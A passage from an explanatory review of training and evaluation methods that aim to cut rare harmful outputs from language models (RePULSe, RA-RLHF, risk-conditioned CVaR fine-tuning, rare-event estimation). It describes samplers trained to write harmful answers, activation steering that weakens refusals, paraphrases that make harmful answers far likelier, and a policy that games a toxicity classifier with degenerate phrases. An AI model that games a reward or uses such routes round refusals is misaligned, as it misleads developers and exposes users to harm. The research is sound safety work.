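RePULSe, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, tries to supply those copies. It trains a second language model, the sampler, to imitate this distribution:

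σ(output) ∝ p(output) × e^(−βr(output))

Here p is the policy's current probability of the output, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly the sampler favours low rewards. The factor p keeps it on outputs that the policy might really produce. Each training step then has four parts:

1. The sampler writes several answers to a prompt, and importance weights correct for the difference between the sampler and σ.
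2. The sampler learns from these weighted answers. Its loss penalises it for missing any kind of bad output that σ includes.
3. The policy writes its own answers and receives an ordinary update towards higher average reward.
4. The policy also lowers the probability of the sampler's weighted answers, with a strength that the designer sets.

Clipping the scores would interfere with this search. With β = 1, an answer scoring −10 gets about 1,100 times the weight of an equally likely answer scoring −3. If scores were clipped to ±1, answers at −10 and −3 would get the same weight, so the sampler would mostly produce whichever kind was more common.

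Zhao and colleagues also tried a different fourth step, in which the policy learned from how each of the sampler's answers scored relative to their average. Nearly all of these answers were bad, so the update made the least bad ones more likely, and the policy soon learned to write bad answers. GRPO likewise makes an answer with a reward of −2 more likely when it shares a group with one at −1,000.

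### A test with exact probabilities

The first experiment was small enough for Zhao and colleagues to calculate the exact probability of a bad output. DistilGPT2, a small language model, continued the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An output counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swear words. Zhao and colleagues added the probability that the first token was on the list to the probability that only the second was, which they summed over the roughly 50,000 other possible first tokens.

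PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, cut this probability quickly at the start and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it, to a far lower level. All the methods had nearly the same average reward, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the difference.

The experiment had no KL penalty, and by the end the policy was writing phrases such as "member member", which the classifier scored highly. The experiment therefore tests how well each method removes bad outputs, but not the quality of the outputs that remain.

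### Larger models and the price of fewer bad outputs

The larger experiments used SmolLM-135M-Instruct, with answers of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with answers of up to 100. The 20,000 training prompts mixed hostile and ordinary requests. Zhao and colleagues read samples to find a reward below which most answers were egregiously bad, and chose −5 for the smaller model and −7 for the larger one. Most rewards were between −5 and 5 for the smaller model and between −10 and 10 for the larger one.

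RePULSe draws samples from two models at every step. To keep the comparison fair, every method got the same total number of samples, so RePULSe's policy got half as many updates. At low rates of bad output, it still had a higher average return (including the KL penalty) than the alternatives.

The policy with the best return still has some probability of producing bad outputs, because the KL penalty ties it to a starting model that produced them. Any policy that produces fewer has a lower return. Training too strongly against the sampler's answers lowered the average return too much, and training too weakly left more bad outputs.

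Zhao and colleagues found similar results when they measured CVaR over the worst 0.01 per cent of answers for the smaller model and the worst 0.3 per cent for the larger. The smaller model's CVaR is based on five of the 50,000 test answers from each training run, averaged over ten runs. RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack with optimised strings of nonsense tokens, but this test used only ten prompts.

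Whether RePULSe would help a frontier model is uncertain. The experiments used high KL penalties so that training would nearly converge on a small budget. With weaker penalties, RePULSe did worse than standard methods given twice as many policy updates. A model that rarely produces bad outputs at the start also gives the sampler little to learn from. A capable sampler would itself be dangerous if it were stolen or leaked, because it is trained to write harmful answers.

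### Whether a heavier penalty is enough

A designer could simply make low scores worse. Zhao and colleagues tested this with REINFORCE, replacing each reward r with

r − c × e^(−βr)

With c = 3 and β = 0.3, values in the range that worked best, a score of 5 becomes 4.3, a score of −5 becomes −18.4 and a score of −7 becomes −31.5. This spreads low scores further apart, which is the opposite of what clipping does.

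The heavier penalty reduced bad outputs, but RePULSe reached lower rates for a similar average return, both in the larger experiments and in a version of the two-token test with a strong KL penalty. If RePULSe took its bad outputs from the policy instead of the sampler, its average update would match that of a transformed reward, apart from a factor that depends on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested that version, and it also did worse than the full method. RePULSe's advantage therefore seems to come from finding the bad outputs, as the two-output calculation would suggest.

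They also tried subtracting a fixed amount from every score below a threshold. On the smaller model, a threshold of −3 reduced the share of outputs scoring below −5 more than a threshold of −5 did. They suspect that what the model learned from the milder failures carried over to the worse ones. We can't rely on this when the worst outputs have a different cause from the milder ones.

### Hard prompts and rare outputs

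*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) introduces RA-RLHF, which approximates CVaR by running PPO on only the answers with the lowest returns in each batch. Training starts from a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text and uses whole batches at first. It then drops a steadily growing share of the higher-return answers until only the chosen fraction remains. This gradual start guards against the blindness to success seen in the guarded maze.

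The models had to continue film reviews positively, or continue online comments without toxicity. The scores below are averages over the worst prompts in the test set, and higher is better.

| Task and model | Supervised fine-tuning | Standard RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
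| Film reviews, GPT-J | −2.47 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

RA-RLHF did better than standard RLHF across the full set of prompts, and its advantage was largest on those that Chaudhary and colleagues ranked as most negative or toxic. The film review result for GPT-2 varied a lot between the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 for the two RLHF methods. The GPT-J result comes from a single run that covered 70 per cent of the training data. Text quality fell slightly, with GPT-2's perplexity on positive reviews, a measure of how badly it predicts them, rising from 44.3 to 47.4.

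The tail here consists of the worst prompts, which for film reviews were those that themselves scored −2.5 or less, such as the opening of a review that calls the film awful. These hard prompts repeatedly produce poor answers. A rare failure is a terrible answer to a prompt that the model nearly always handles well, so an average over hard prompts is weak evidence about such failures.

Selecting the worst answers in a batch doesn't find rare outputs either. Suppose a batch has 20 hostile prompts and 80 ordinary ones. The answers to the hostile prompts all score −2, while one in 1,000 answers to ordinary prompts scores −10 and the rest score well. About 8 per cent of batches will contain a −10. If training keeps only the worst fifth of each batch, it will keep that answer and give it five times its usual weight, because the average covers 20 answers instead of 100. In the other batches, it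 will keep only the answers to the hostile prompts. The −10 turns up no more often than before, so the stall remains.

### A model with an adjustable risk level

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to each prompt separately, which comes closer to addressing rare outputs. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, and a small network predicts the threshold c in the CVaR formula behind return capping. The formula is applied to each answer's score minus the KL penalty. The policy also receives the risk level α as an input, so a user can choose the level of caution after training.

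Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, with further tests on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For comparison they trained separate RA-RLHF models at fixed levels. These are Pythia-70M's averages over the worst fifth of outputs, where higher is better:

| Model | Film reviews | RealToxicityPrompts | Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.52 | −0.46 | −2.83 |
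| RA-RLHF trained at 90% | 0.29 | −0.29 | 5.57 |
| RA-RLHF trained at 10% | 0.66 | −0.11 | 8.48 |
| Risk-conditioned, set to 20% | 0.67 | −0.11 | 8.54 |

Training at 90 per cent is nearly the same as training on the average. On film reviews, it raised the average score of the worst 80 per cent of outputs from 0.57 to 0.89, but the worst fifth scored lower than before fine-tuning. That decline could be noise, because the score for the worst fifth varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.25. However, the gap between training at 90 and at 10 per cent appears in all three tasks. On safety prompts, the model trained at 10 per cent also had a higher average over the worst 80 per cent of outputs, at 9.14 against 8.74, but on film reviews its average was lower, at 0.79 against 0.89.

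The risk-conditioned model had never trained at the 20 per cent risk level but nearly matched an RA-RLHF model trained for that level. However, all its training levels were 10 per cent or higher. A group of 16 answers to one prompt would contain a one-in-a-thousand output less than 2 per cent of the time, so this method also depends on outputs that rarely appear in its training samples.

### Estimating outputs that tests would miss

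Very rare outputs are also scarce in testing, so it is hard to check whether any of these methods works on them. Measuring a probability of one in 100,000 by ordinary sampling takes around a million answers to a single prompt.

Angell and colleagues sample instead from an unsafe version of the model. They make the model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations, then correct for the change with importance sampling. This matched ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harm.

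The estimates also showed that rewording a prompt can make a rare harmful output much more likely. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about five in a trillion. Among 25 paraphrases of that request, none written as an attack, the highest chance was 1.5 in 1,000. A low figure for a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe on the topic.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which needs no unsafe version of the model. It pauses the model partway through its answers, copies the beginnings that seem likely to turn harmful and discards some of the others. Suppose 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01 and five look dangerous. The method might continue 50 copies from the dangerous group, which share its total weight of 0.05, and 50 from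 the rest, which share 0.95. If one dangerous copy ends in a harmful answer, it adds 0.001 to the estimated probability of harm, whereas an estimate from 100 ordinary samples can't fall between zero and 0.01. Misjudging which beginnings are dangerous makes the estimate noisier, but it is still right on average.

A developer also needs to estimate the risk from prompts that no one has tried yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful output and extrapolate from the ten riskiest. Extreme value theory suggests that, far enough into the tail, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the negative logarithm has fallen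 from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts is then 10^(−2.67), or about 0.002, and for 100,000 it is about 0.017.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the true value in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in for harmful answers in general. The forecasts also assume that future users will send the same kinds of prompts, but determined attackers will send different ones.

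Estimates of this kind can fail badly at the smallest probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods on transformers with one, two or four layers, where random inputs triggered a particular output with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned zero. Two leading methods avoided this problem. One of them tended to overestimate, and which of the two scored better depended on the loss. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate of a tenth of the true probability and 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, so the method that overestimated could score better. The more accurate method generally scored better when the loss penalized errors in both directions about equally. Parulekar and Liu recommend choosing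 the loss to suit the use, and people auditing a model for catastrophic outputs have good reason to prefer overestimates.

### The missing test of reward clipping

No published study appears to vary reward clipping alone and measure how often a model produces severe outputs. Zheng and colleagues varied reward clipping in RLHF, but judged the models by training stability and human preference for their answers. Zhao and colleagues counted severe outputs, but varied the penalty and the sampling. The claim that clipping makes a language model's worst outputs more common is therefore still a prediction from the arithmetic of the scores.

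In a simple experiment, a developer could train copies of one model with different floors on the score, keep the ceiling and everything else fixed, and count the test answers whose unclipped score falls below some very low value. Training would have to leave out whitening by each batch's standard deviation, because it could hide the size of a disaster whatever the floor. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a rate of one such answer in 10,000 from one in 5,000, the developer would need about 240,000 answers from each model. Importance sampling as efficient as that of Angell and colleagues might reduce this to between 12,000 and 24,000.
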